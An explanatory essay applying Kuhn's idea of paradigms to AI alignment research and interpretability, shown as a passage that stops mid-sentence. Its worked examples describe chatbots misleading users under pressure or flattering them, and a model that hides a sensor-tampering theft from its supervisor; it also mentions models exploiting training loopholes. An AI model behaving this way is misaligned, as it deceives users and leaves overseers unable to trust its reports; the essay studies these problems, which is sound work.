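# Problem formulation in preparadigmatic alignment research and in benchmark-driven machine learning

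## Kuhn's terms, alignment research and the meaning of problem formulation

Problem formulation means turning a vague concern into a question with defined terms, admissible evidence and a test of success. In AI alignment, research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, researchers disagree about how much of the remaining work is of this kind. Some hold that the field has no settled problems, metrics or model solutions. They argue that it therefore needs people who are good at framing questions, and that training in machine learning does not teach this skill. Others reply that parts of alignment already have all three, or that this description, which comes from the philosophy of science, fits the field badly. The answer affects how to train researchers and how much to expect from AI systems, which now perform well on some alignment problems that people have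 already made measurable.

Suppose a team has 10,000 photographs of skin, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and a rule that counts correct answers. If a new method raises the count from 9,100 to 9,300, it is better by that rule, and nobody on the team had to decide what "correct" means. Machine learning researchers call such a fixed task, with its data and scoring rule, a benchmark. Now suppose someone asks the same team whether a chatbot is deceptive. The chatbot repeats a medical myth that was common in its training text, praises a weak business plan because the user seems attached to it, leaves a side effect out of its account of a drug, and bluffs in poker. The team has nothing to count until somebody decides which of these are deception, and that decision will determine what data the team collects and whether a low count is good news.

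### Kuhn's account of a maturing science

The vocabulary of the dispute comes from Thomas Kuhn, who trained as a physicist and became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced his main idea to a year he spent among social scientists, who openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom had such disagreements, yet he doubted that their answers were firmer or more lasting. He concluded that they shared a set of recognised achievements, which he called paradigms, and took model problems and solutions from them. An achievement counts as a paradigm if it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve.

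A field without such an achievement is preparadigmatic. Its schools do not yet agree on problems, methods or what counts as a solution. Kuhn credited the people in such a field with real discoveries and did not think they were bad scientists. But each author has to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and writes as much to answer the other schools as to describe nature. Researchers collect facts without ranking their importance, because every fact that might bear on the subject seems equally relevant.

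Kuhn illustrated this with electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as the basic phenomena, explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Another group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group began from conduction and described electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. The disagreement also affected which observations people recorded. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it. The bounce looked mechanical, so it did not seem to be a fact about electricity.

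In the 1740s several people who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it. They held a glass vial of water in one hand, let the water touch a conductor hanging from an electrical machine, then took the vial away and touched the water with the free hand, which gave them a severe shock. Further experiments, many by Benjamin Franklin, showed that the device (the Leyden jar) needed a conducting coat outside as well as inside, and that the fluid did not really collect in the jar. Franklin had to revise the fluid theory drastically to explain this, and his success was the best argument he had for the new version. The theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn thought it could become a paradigm anyway, because a theory only has to seem better than its competitors, and no paradigm ever explains every fact that people can bring against it.

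Electricians afterwards worked on a different kind of problem. They could take the foundations for granted, write short articles for one another and build special equipment for a narrow purpose. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure electrical force with ordinary pan balances and found no regular pattern. Charles Coulomb built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already accepted that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, and that force was the one he could expect to depend simply on distance. Electricians also came to agree on which disputes were not worth pursuing. When Robert Symmer proposed in 1759 that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, his colleagues stayed divided for years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and both sides kept using Franklin's theory.

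Kuhn calls research of this kind normal science. Its practitioners measure more precisely the facts that the paradigm treats as revealing, bring theory and observation into closer agreement, and clarify what the paradigm left vague. Their problems are puzzles, like crosswords, because the solver has good reason to think that a solution exists and rules limit what counts as one. A child who makes an attractive picture by scattering jigsaw pieces on a table has not solved the jigsaw. Similarly, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must show, from optical theory, that its readings are the values that enter the theory as wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may well conclude that the builder has measured nothing.

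Researchers learn these rules mostly by example. Kuhn observed that physics students often report understanding a chapter perfectly but being unable to do the problems at the end of it. They get unstuck when they see that a new problem is like one they have already met. Exemplars are the solved problems that teach students to see these similarities, and working scientists use them too. Christiaan Huygens analysed the swing of a solid pendulum by imagining it as a collection of Galileo's point-like pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli later found the speed at which water leaves a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of an exemplar. It suggests new puzzles, suggests how to approach them, and is the standard by which researchers judge proposed solutions. The comparison between alignment and machine learning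 is complicated partly because a benchmark performs some of these functions.

An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations researchers drew from their paradigm, and most anomalies cause no alarm. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but the rest kept it, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law. A crisis begins when an anomaly remains unresolved and comes to seem more than just another puzzle. Researchers then produce more and more divergent versions of the theory, and the rules of normal science become less clear. Kuhn wrote that research in a crisis resembles preparadigmatic research, except that the area of disagreement is smaller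 and clearer. Even in a crisis, scientists do not give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

### Pressing problems and the Postscript of 1969

Philosophers were hostile to the book, largely because they thought it made science irrational, but its terms spread well beyond philosophy. Alignment researchers who use them tend to remember the broad story of chaos followed by consensus, but two of Kuhn's more specific claims matter more to the argument about alignment.

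Kuhn wrote that "the really pressing problems", such as a cure for cancer or the design of a lasting peace, are often not puzzles at all, because they may have no solution. Assembling pieces picked at random from two jigsaws is hard, but it does not test skill, since the pieces may not fit together. Kuhn added that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems, because its members cannot state those problems with the concepts and instruments they have. He thought this partly explained why normal science moves quickly, because researchers spend their time on problems where failure probably means they were not clever enough.

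Keeping very capable AI systems under human control looks more like designing a lasting peace than finding the law of electrical force, because nobody has shown that it can be done and people care about it for reasons outside science. A paradigm would therefore have drawbacks as well as benefits for alignment, since researchers who acquired one might make quick progress on puzzles that no longer served the purpose of the work. But Kuhn wrote only that pressing problems are "often" not puzzles, and nothing in the passage rules out deriving puzzles from them, as cancer researchers regularly do. The fact that such a puzzle can be solved doesn't show that it still bears on the disease.

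The other claim, from the Postscript that Kuhn wrote in 1969 for a new edition, is that all scientific communities, including the early schools, share the sorts of things he had called a paradigm. This changes what "preparadigmatic" can mean. The first edition mostly reads as if a field starts without a paradigm and then acquires one, although its preface conceded that this was too schematic and that each early school follows "something much like a paradigm". In the Postscript, Kuhn dropped the idea of a first acquisition. Maturity, he wrote, changes "not the presence of a paradigm but rather its nature". A mature community's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a truly clever practitioner will succeed.

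On this revised view, an alignment school's maturity depends on whether its members can recognise a good puzzle and can expect that skill will be enough to solve it. Shared concepts, methods and favourite papers do not establish maturity, since Franklin's rivals had the equivalent. Calling a school "preparadigmatic" therefore does not imply that it lacks them.

In the Postscript, Kuhn also distinguished two senses of "paradigm", the whole body of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares, and the exemplars within it. He insisted that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject matter. He had in mind groups of perhaps a hundred people, and thought a revolution might matter only to a community of fewer than twenty-five. A single judgment about whether "alignment" has a paradigm may therefore cover several communities.

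### Alignment research and its subfields

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge themselves. Agent foundations is theoretical research on how to define agency, goals and related concepts. In preference learning, researchers train models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Evaluation researchers build tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted tendencies. Researchers who work on "model organisms" train a model to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal, to study that fault. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its users, and look for safeguards that hold even then. Robustness researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and for training that prevents the misbehaviour.

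Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, a term from Kuhn. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes a field whose researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, but do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Dovetail therefore states many of its research problems as searches for a definition, or as "deconfusion", which means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason with. People studying electricity in 1740 were in a comparable position. They could observe sparks, attraction and conduction, but disagreed about which of these depended on the others. Dovetail's description is most reliable for agent foundations, its own subject. The page extends the label to alignment in general without giving evidence on the other subfields, some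 of which have far more data and experiments.

### The steps of problem formulation

Earlier researchers had already defined most of the problem Coulomb worked on. They had decided that the force between charges was worth measuring, what a charge was, and which readings would count. A researcher who starts with only a concern has to make these decisions and others, about six in total.

1. Pick the phenomenon, out of everything that the concern might cover.
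2. Define the terms, so that two people who look at the same case can agree on whether it falls under them.
3. Choose a setting to study: a model, a task or a mathematical idealisation in which the phenomenon occurs and the researcher can vary it.
4. Say what evidence counts, and which results would look like success without being success.
5. Say what would count as solved, before the results come in.
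6. Check that solving the problem would matter, in the sense that an answer in the chosen setting would ease the original concern.

Researchers seldom take these steps in order, because difficulties with the evidence often make them revisit the definition. The steps can give a concern most of the features of a puzzle, but they cannot guarantee that a solution exists. The check on whether a solution would matter has no counterpart in a jigsaw. It guards against the danger Kuhn described, that a community will work happily on problems that are no longer connected to the pressing one.

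The steps can turn the concern "make the AI honest" into quite different problems. Suppose a researcher studies a chatbot that tells people one thing when it has a reason to mislead them and another when it has none. She defines a dishonest statement as one that contradicts what the model believes. This separates honesty from accuracy, since a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it believes so is honest but wrong. She defines a belief as the answer the model gives consistently when she asks the same question in several neutral wordings. She then writes a few hundred factual questions and asks each one again in a scenario that puts pressure on the model, such as playing a company spokesman who would rather not mention a product recall. Her evidence is the rate at which answers under pressure contradict neutral ones. She drops questions on which the neutral answers vary,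 and she tracks refusals because a model that stops answering would lower the rate without becoming more honest. She will consider the problem solved if contradictions fall below one in a hundred, with no rise in refusals, in kinds of scenario that nobody used in training. The result would matter to anyone who relies on a commercial chatbot, provided that the neutral answers reflect what the model believes.

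A colleague with the same concern picks another phenomenon: an AI system that has information its supervisors cannot check. He calls the system honest if its answers track the information it uses itself, and dishonest if they track what a supervisor would accept. Alignment researchers know this problem as eliciting latent knowledge. In his experiment, a model controls a simulated vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences of actions end with a thief taking the diamond and fixing a photograph of it in front of the lens. The supervisor sees only the camera picture, while the experimenter keeps a record of what happened. In most of the data the camera works, and a model that reports the facts gives the same answers as one that imitates the supervisor's beliefs, so only the cases of tampering can distinguish them. The colleague will call the problem solved if a training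 method that uses only labels the supervisor could produce yields a model that reports the theft, even after kinds of tampering absent from training. A stricter researcher would ask for an argument that training could not have produced the imitator. Success would matter for systems whose work people cannot follow, unless the hidden fact is much easier to find inside the model in the toy vault than it would be in a real system.

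The same model can count as honest under one formulation and dishonest under the other. Suppose a model has learned to say whatever a careful human observer would believe. Its answers are the same with and without pressure, so it gets a perfect score on the spokesman scenarios, but it also tells the vault's supervisor that the diamond is safe after a theft that such an observer would miss. Another model might report every theft faithfully and still deny the recall when asked to act as a spokesman. A higher score on either test cannot show which test to use, because each test assumes its own definition of honesty.

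The chatbot from the beginning presents the same difficulty. If it repeats the medical myth in both neutral and pressured settings, the researcher with the scenarios counts it as honest. Her colleague would want to know whether the model has better information but gives the popular answer anyway. Neither would catch the chatbot's omission of the side effect, because the omission contradicted nothing the chatbot had said elsewhere, and the chatbot might have described the side effect correctly if the user had known to ask. Someone who regards omission as the most dangerous form of deception would have to return to the definition and formulate a third problem.

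## The case that alignment lacks a paradigm and needs people who can frame problems

A complexity theorist, who studies how much time or memory computers need to solve different kinds of problems, can usually tell what a new paper adds to her field without knowing who wrote it. Most papers contain one of a few types of result. A lower bound, for example, proves that no method can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps, and a completeness proof shows that a problem is as hard as any other in its class. She learned in her training how each type contributes to the field's larger aim of defining classes of problems and proving that they differ.

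Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who has written about the field's methods, observed that readers of the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, cannot do the same. They mainly use a new post's author and a few keywords to connect it with one of several schools. His examples included the school around the researcher Paul Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s work on "embedded agency", which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Knowing the school helps a reader guess what the author assumed, but not what the post contributes to the field as a whole. Shimi concluded that alignment, unlike complexity theory, lacks a paradigm.

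The comparison is a little unfair, because people use a forum for speculative work that they would not send to a journal. A paper that reports results on a standard robustness test is easier to fit into a field than most posts are. But Shimi had identified an issue Kuhn also cared about, whether a stranger can judge a piece of work by standards its author shares.

### Shimi's framework and Kokotajlo's reply

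Shimi states the alignment problem as "make AIs well-behaved" and leaves both terms undefined. "AIs" stands for the systems people will end up building, and "well-behaved" for what people want those systems to do. Some researchers work on defining the terms, for instance by forecasting what kind of AI will arrive or by proposing a property that a well-behaved system should have. Others explore the proposed definitions, because a definition's consequences aren't immediately clear. The rest take a definition of each term for granted and try to solve the resulting problem or prove that it has no solution.

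Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann did the last of these. They took "AIs" to mean systems that learn by trial and error, and "well-behaved" to mean acting on the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. They then proved that behaviour does not determine preferences, even for an observer who favours simple explanations, because the same actions fit many different mixtures of goals and mistakes. Other work combines several kinds of contribution. "Logical Induction", which presents a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved, first defines a standard for such probabilities and then shows that a program can meet it. Shimi thought every proposed solution assumes some answer to both questions, and he wanted authors to state theirs, but he did not ask them to wait until the definitions were finished.

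Shimi had heard people say in conversation that alignment should become paradigmatic. He saw two ways to do this and rejected both. The first was to organise the field around a single idea, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make alignment easy. He considered this work valuable but too slow to rely on. A field's first paradigm seldom suits the questions that later researchers consider fundamental, and better ones take at least decades to develop, while powerful AI might arrive sooner. The second was to fix the meanings of "AIs" and "well-behaved" and make everyone work within them. Researchers would then make progress on a clear problem without knowing whether it was the right one, since they were still very unsure what "well-behaved" should mean. He preferred to let several pairs of definitions coexist while some researchers kept examining the assumptions behind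 them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that Shimi's proposal was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic. In Kokotajlo's view, a body of research can be more or less paradigmatic, and paradigms can contain smaller ones. Because Shimi wanted parts of alignment to have paradigms and had proposed a structure to hold them together, Kokotajlo thought he was making the whole field somewhat more paradigmatic, though loosely enough to avoid the dangers he had described. Shimi largely agreed. But he insisted that alignment would always need separate places for "AIs" and "well-behaved", however mature the field became, because it exists to solve a problem and not just to study a phenomenon.

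Kokotajlo also asked what anyone should do differently as a result, since researchers already seemed wary of committing to one approach. Shimi answered that the framework would help people see where existing proposals agree and differ. His argument therefore supports a habit of stating one's definitions. It gives no reason to think only certain people can acquire it, and Shimi remarked that all researchers do a little philosophy of science when they choose what to work on.

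### Wentworth's advice to newcomers

Time alone might not give alignment a paradigm, because the problem lies largely in the future. Shimi, in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, compared the field to curing a disease that does not exist yet, so doctors have no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of agency, made the same point in the "Preparadigmicity" section of *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), where he described alignment as largely a future problem with a technology nobody has invented. He argued that researchers lacked both the answers and "the right frames for thinking about the problems", so finding those frames was a central part of the job.

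Wentworth explained what he meant by a frame the following month, in *The Plan* (2021). Engineers who launch satellites know which questions to ask, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore and how to divide the job into parts, and they can expect all of this to hold for the next satellite. Alignment researchers can make up a frame too, but Wentworth saw strong reasons to doubt that it would apply to new kinds of AI. He listed questions that he thought nobody knew how to approach, including whether a bacterium is an agent, what sort of thing "human values" are, and how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another.

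Wentworth used this to argue against the usual engineering method of building something, measuring it and improving it. A company that tests endless changes to its website will not become profitable if it measures the wrong thing, and no reasonable number of improvements to a glider's range will get it to the moon. Researchers can invent measures of alignment, but he did not expect higher scores on them to bring anyone much closer to aligning a very capable system. He still saw a use for experiments. He pointed out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he wanted researchers to build devices that forced them to make a confusing concept precise.

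People with different frames can also disagree about what a single problem is for. MIRI's researchers studied how an agent could make copies or successors of itself, and they framed this as a question about what one proof system can prove about the next. Wentworth thought the problem should serve as a first model of evolution, so that a theorist could add small mutations to the copies and compare the results with living things. He objected to the choice of question, and a proof could not settle that disagreement.

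The guide therefore advises newcomers to draw up their own agenda, since they cannot borrow one, and preferably to do so without committing to the strategies of senior researchers. Wentworth recommends starting with two questions he named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Hamming used to join the chemists at lunch and ask them about the important problems in chemistry. Eventually he asked why they were working on anything else, and he had to find another table. Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was not knowing what was holding alignment back or how their own work would help. He added that good answers to Hamming's questions were probably enough to win a grant, but were not the only way into the field. Steven Byrnes, for instance, began by aiming to write useful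 comments on other people's posts and later became a funded researcher.

Newcomers also have to explain their frames, because their readers do not share them. Wentworth compared them to the early writers on optics whom Kuhn described. He advised newcomers to write down why they chose a problem, where their intuitions came from and what success would look like, with plenty of examples. He thought people were likelier to do this well mainly if they had knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. His own ideas drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, but he admitted that nobody yet knew which combination of subjects was right.

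In *The Plan*, Wentworth expected the field to become basically paradigmatic within about five years. He hoped that a way to measure abstractions, the high-level concepts a mind uses to summarise details, would do for alignment what the thermometer did for the study of heat. He has made some progress on the theory. In a box of gas, collisions soon wipe out almost everything an observer knew about the individual molecules, and only their total energy, their number and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction. This is true for any observer, so those quantities are natural summaries of the gas. Wentworth developed the idea of a "natural latent" to identify such summaries in general. But in *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly update, he wrote that he did not yet know what the next advance would look like. One reader complained that he was trying to build a general theory from too few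 examples. The five years are now nearly over. The outcome is consistent with Wentworth's view that alignment has no paradigm, but also with the possibility that he has been looking for one in the wrong place.

### Why researchers might drift to easier problems

By the end of 2024 Wentworth had stopped hoping for a paradigm that would speed up the work. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he called a post-mortem, he compared the field to a drunk who loses his keys in the park and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. In 2021 he had said the field had no reliable frames. Now he conceded that "some degree of paradigm formation" had taken place, but around problems researchers had picked because they were easy.

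He imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in the vault experiment. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth thought AI companies select in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer a safety theory that permits it.

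A third researcher, Carol, also works on latent knowledge. She notices that a system that tampers with its sensors could hide its failures, and she briefly wonders whether one could do without sensor feedback altogether. She can't see where to begin, so she goes back to an easier version of the problem. She may later tell herself that this is still useful progress, or that future AI systems will deal with the rest.

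Wentworth assumed that most researchers behave like this and referred doubters to earlier essays. The story of Alice and Bob shows how a field could drift without anyone acting foolishly, but he acknowledged that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones. Some alignment researchers, including Thomas Kwa, think he misjudged the field.

He blamed recruitment. Many newcomers came from student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and he thought typical science undergraduates didn't know enough to find a way into the hard problems. In his experience, physicists often saw one immediately. He thought the work required roughly the general technical skill of a physics postdoc, and said a doctorate in machine learning does not provide comparable skill. He had tried to train people himself and had found no substitute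 for years of study. One reviewer of the post replied that he was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of the scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another found much of the post insightful but thought people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed a different set of abilities for preparadigmatic work, including inventing new concepts, moving easily between details and the big picture, noticing one's own confusion and, above all, being willing to stay confused for years. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory. Wentworth answered that he valued physicists mainly for how much applied mathematics they know, because people usually get started on a hard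 problem by seeing that it resembles something familiar. Another reader objected that the list was based on famous successes, and that many other people may have been just as obsessed and independent but spent their lives on questions that led nowhere.

### Benson-Tilsen on the core problems

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on alignment for about a decade, goes further than Wentworth. He wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) for people who want to work out how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does what humans would want. By "pre-paradigm" he means that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to look for a solution. This differs from Kuhn's sense, because a field could be pre-paradigm in Benson-Tilsen's sense even if everyone in it agreed. He and Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, have also debated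 whether interpretability already has a paradigm.

Benson-Tilsen advises newcomers to read a few technical essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and not much more. Reading will not tell them what the problems are because, in his view, the field has neither stated its problems well nor chosen between them. He advises them to identify which of their beliefs they have taken from other people, and then begin to doubt those beliefs. He warns that this doubt is easy to fake. "Alignment to what?" is a serious question, but someone may ask it because it was the first one that came to mind, and may be using it to avoid listening to a colleague.

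His main exercise is a game called Builder/Breaker. The researcher proposes a complete design for a useful and safe AGI, looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work, and repeats this many times. He recommends complete designs for beginners because someone who studies a single component can leave the hard part to another component without noticing. After each failure, he wants them to propose a sweeping generalisation, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and try to refute that too. For example, someone who decides that studying neurons is too indirect a way to understand human minds should consider whether the same objection applies to interpreting neural networks.

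A reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether recent experiments counted as alignment research, mentioning work in which models that learn to exploit loopholes during training go on to misbehave more widely unless the training presents the exploitation as acceptable. Benson-Tilsen replied that they barely did. Such experiments weaken the analogy with a disease that has no patients, since researchers can now produce some of the symptoms. Benson-Tilsen compared the situation to ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon. He likened most current experiments to better naked-eye drawings of the moon, and some interpretability research to grinding stones, which might eventually lead to telescopes. He likened most work in agent foundations to mathematicians amusing themselves, which might one day lead to calculus but would take far too long. He valued some of the experiments for making the risks clearer to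 other people.

This shows that Benson-Tilsen is not simply defending theorists against experimenters. He says that he gives his advice "without evidence or justification", and that he does not know how well his mentoring has worked. The advice is useful mainly as an experienced researcher's description of what framing a problem involves from day to day.

### Angelou's comparison with alchemy

Eleni Angelou, who has studied alignment through the philosophy of science, agrees that the field is preparadigmatic. In 2022 she counted three main directions of research and found no agreement on which was most likely to succeed. The field also lacked the journals, regular conferences and university courses that usually accompany a first paradigm. Unlike Shimi, she wants the field to reach normal science, which she considers a requirement for solving alignment. Benson-Tilsen is less hopeful about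 this because he thinks ordinary science is too slow for the task.

Angelou compares alignment researchers with alchemists. The alchemists shared aims, such as turning other metals into gold and finding a source of eternal youth, but they were confused about their methods and did not know whether they would succeed. Like alignment researchers, they were looking for something that did not exist yet and would change the world if they found it. Angelou draws the comparison to ask what turned alchemy into chemistry, not to accuse alignment researchers of mysticism. She suggests that alignment may first need its own phlogiston. Chemists once believed that burning materials released this substance. It did not exist, but it gave them a theory to work with until they discovered oxygen. She admits that scientific change is rarely so straightforward.

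The comparison also suggests a danger that she does not stress, which is that alignment could become a science but give up its aim, as chemists gave up on producing eternal youth. Wentworth's complaint about the streetlight is that alignment has already begun to lose sight of its aim.

Angelou recommends helping the field mature by clarifying concepts such as agency and intelligence, a task for which philosophers have useful tools. She also raises the objection that philosophers have seldom sped up a science in this way. They would probably have to work as scientists, and scientists would have to become more philosophical.

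### The argument in premises

Each of these authors makes a different part of the case. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Alignment researchers do not share an account of which problems are central, how to measure progress on them or what a solution would look like.
2. Where researchers lack such an account, somebody has to formulate a problem well before work on it can count as progress.
3. Higher scores on the alignment problems that people have already made measurable will not do this job, because those problems may not capture what matters in much more capable systems.
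4. Formulating problems well takes a skill that people can lack even if they are very good at solving problems that others have formulated.
5. Machine learning research organised around benchmarks mostly trains and rewards the solving of formulated problems.

Therefore, alignment needs people who are good at formulating problems, and it cannot rely on training in machine learning to supply them.

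Shimi, Wentworth and Angelou all argue for premise 1 with examples. Most of these come from theoretical work and date from 2021 or 2022, so they are weaker evidence about subfields with more experiments. The post-mortem also suggests another version of the premise, in which researchers do share standards but apply them to the wrong problems.

Premise 2 follows almost directly from what problem formulation means, but it doesn't settle how many researchers need to formulate problems. Franklin's theory allowed other electricians to take the foundations for granted. A field with a few people who formulate problems well might get by with many others who only solve those problems.

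For premise 3, Wentworth relies mainly on analogies. Gliders are a poor start for a trip to the moon, but nobody knows whether today's models are an equally poor start for aligning future ones, and some people who once worried about this now worry less. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. These are two people's opinions, and Transformer itself judged that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

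The authors mostly assume premise 4, the step from "no paradigm" to "a distinct skill". Shimi does not claim it. Wentworth comes closest to arguing for it when he reports that physicists find ways to approach problems that defeat other people, but those physicists may simply know more mathematics or be better at research of every kind. Benson-Tilsen describes practices and adds that some readers may not be cut out for them. None of them compares people who frame problems well with people who solve them well to see whether they are different people.

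*Who ordered alignment's apple* likens science to a professional baseball player's ability to catch a fly ball, which he does reliably but cannot explain. If framing problems is like this, the people who are best at it may give unreliable accounts of what it takes, and a newcomer who follows their advice may not learn it.

Premise 5 has the least support. Wentworth's remark about machine learning PhDs concerns general technical skill, especially mathematical knowledge, and he offers no evidence about how students in that field learn to handle unclear questions. The premise would be false if these students regularly learned to invent and criticise the tasks and measures their field uses to compare methods.

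## The case that interpretability already has a paradigm

Lee Sharkey rejects premise 1 for his own subfield, mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to find the computations inside a trained neural network. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argues that the subfield has had a paradigm from the start because its researchers adopted one from neuroscience. He doesn't think it is a very good paradigm, and he believes its current version is in crisis.

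### Looking for computations inside a network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer combines the numbers using stored values, called weights, to produce a new list for the next layer. Researchers call the numbers in these intermediate lists activations, and a neuron is one position in a list. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so nobody writes down a method for the task.

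Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a neural network is a strange object of science. Researchers can read every weight, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number in the middle of a calculation, which no biologist can do with a cell. Yet they usually cannot say how the network does its task. They look for "features", the variables the network computes with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit both to explain what they observe.

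Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly. It might have memorised a table of sums, or it might add the units, carry the one and add the tens. An explanation that predicts only the answers cannot distinguish these two methods. A mechanistic explanation also has to match the steps in between, and a researcher can test it by interfering with them. If she thinks certain neurons handle the carrying, blocking them should change the network's answer to 27 + 35 from 62 to 52, but not its answer to 21 + 35, which requires no carrying.

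### What the subfield took from neuroscience

Sharkey traces the subfield's ideas to computational neuroscience and to connectionism, a tradition that models thought as the activity of networks of simple units. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, that representations can be superimposed, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

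He finds the same continuity in the methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what individual brain cells do by finding what made them respond most. Interpretability researchers similarly search a dataset for the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron. Just as neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain to see what stops working, interpretability researchers switch off parts of a network. The two fields also accept similar findings as contributions. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to the actress Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump in 2021.

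One reader with a background in neuroscience found some of these parallels superficial. Many of the shared ideas date from a period when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, so they do not clearly belong to neuroscience. Removing a part to see what happens is about the most basic experiment in any science. The reader agreed that computational neuroscience was the best candidate if one had to choose an existing paradigm other than machine learning, but called that a low bar. Another reader complained that Sharkey had left out a large literature on explainable machine learning, which discusses many of the same difficulties. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the subfield, partly explains such gaps. According to the survey, early mechanistic work appeared mostly on blogs and forums, and a separate community formed to interpret language models without knowing much about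 that work.

Even if Sharkey is right about the inheritance, it doesn't show that interpretability has a paradigm on Kuhn's revised view. Franklin's rivals also shared concepts and methods, but they lacked puzzles that skill could be expected to solve, and Sharkey himself says that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of agreement. It is a list of problems written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and several smaller laboratories. People who can write such a list together share a view of what matters, though they may still disagree about what an answer would look like.

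Sharkey also concedes that anyone who regards the subfield as part of machine learning could reasonably call it preparadigmatic, because its members have had to fight for recognition there and to establish an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. He prefers the comparison with neuroscience because it fits how he came to the work, and he considers the two views compatible. Whether Premise 1 is true of these researchers could then depend on which parent field one compares them with.

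### Single neurons and the problem of superposition

Sharkey draws a stronger argument from the history of the subfield, which he divides into two "waves", meaning small paradigms within the larger one.

From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied single neurons. Many people in deep learning doubted that a network contained any structure a person could understand, so just finding and documenting some was a contribution. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, for example, made pictures of what the middle layers of an image classifier responded to. By 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues had described features as the basic units of a network and the weights as connecting them into "circuits".

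Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so a researcher who labels it "cat" will misread the network whenever a car appears. Neuroscientists had known about such neurons under another name since perhaps 1998. Sharkey thinks interpretability researchers ran into a crisis partly because they had not brought over this part of their own paradigm from neuroscience.

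The most widely supported explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three features as directions on a plane, 120 degrees apart. The features remain distinguishable as long as they seldom occur together. But each neuron then helps represent more than one feature, so reading neurons one at a time gives confusing results. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in very small networks, and researchers began looking for a practical way to separate the features.

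### Sparse dictionaries and their anomalies

The method they chose, sparse dictionary learning, also came from neuroscience. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, the dictionary, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them:

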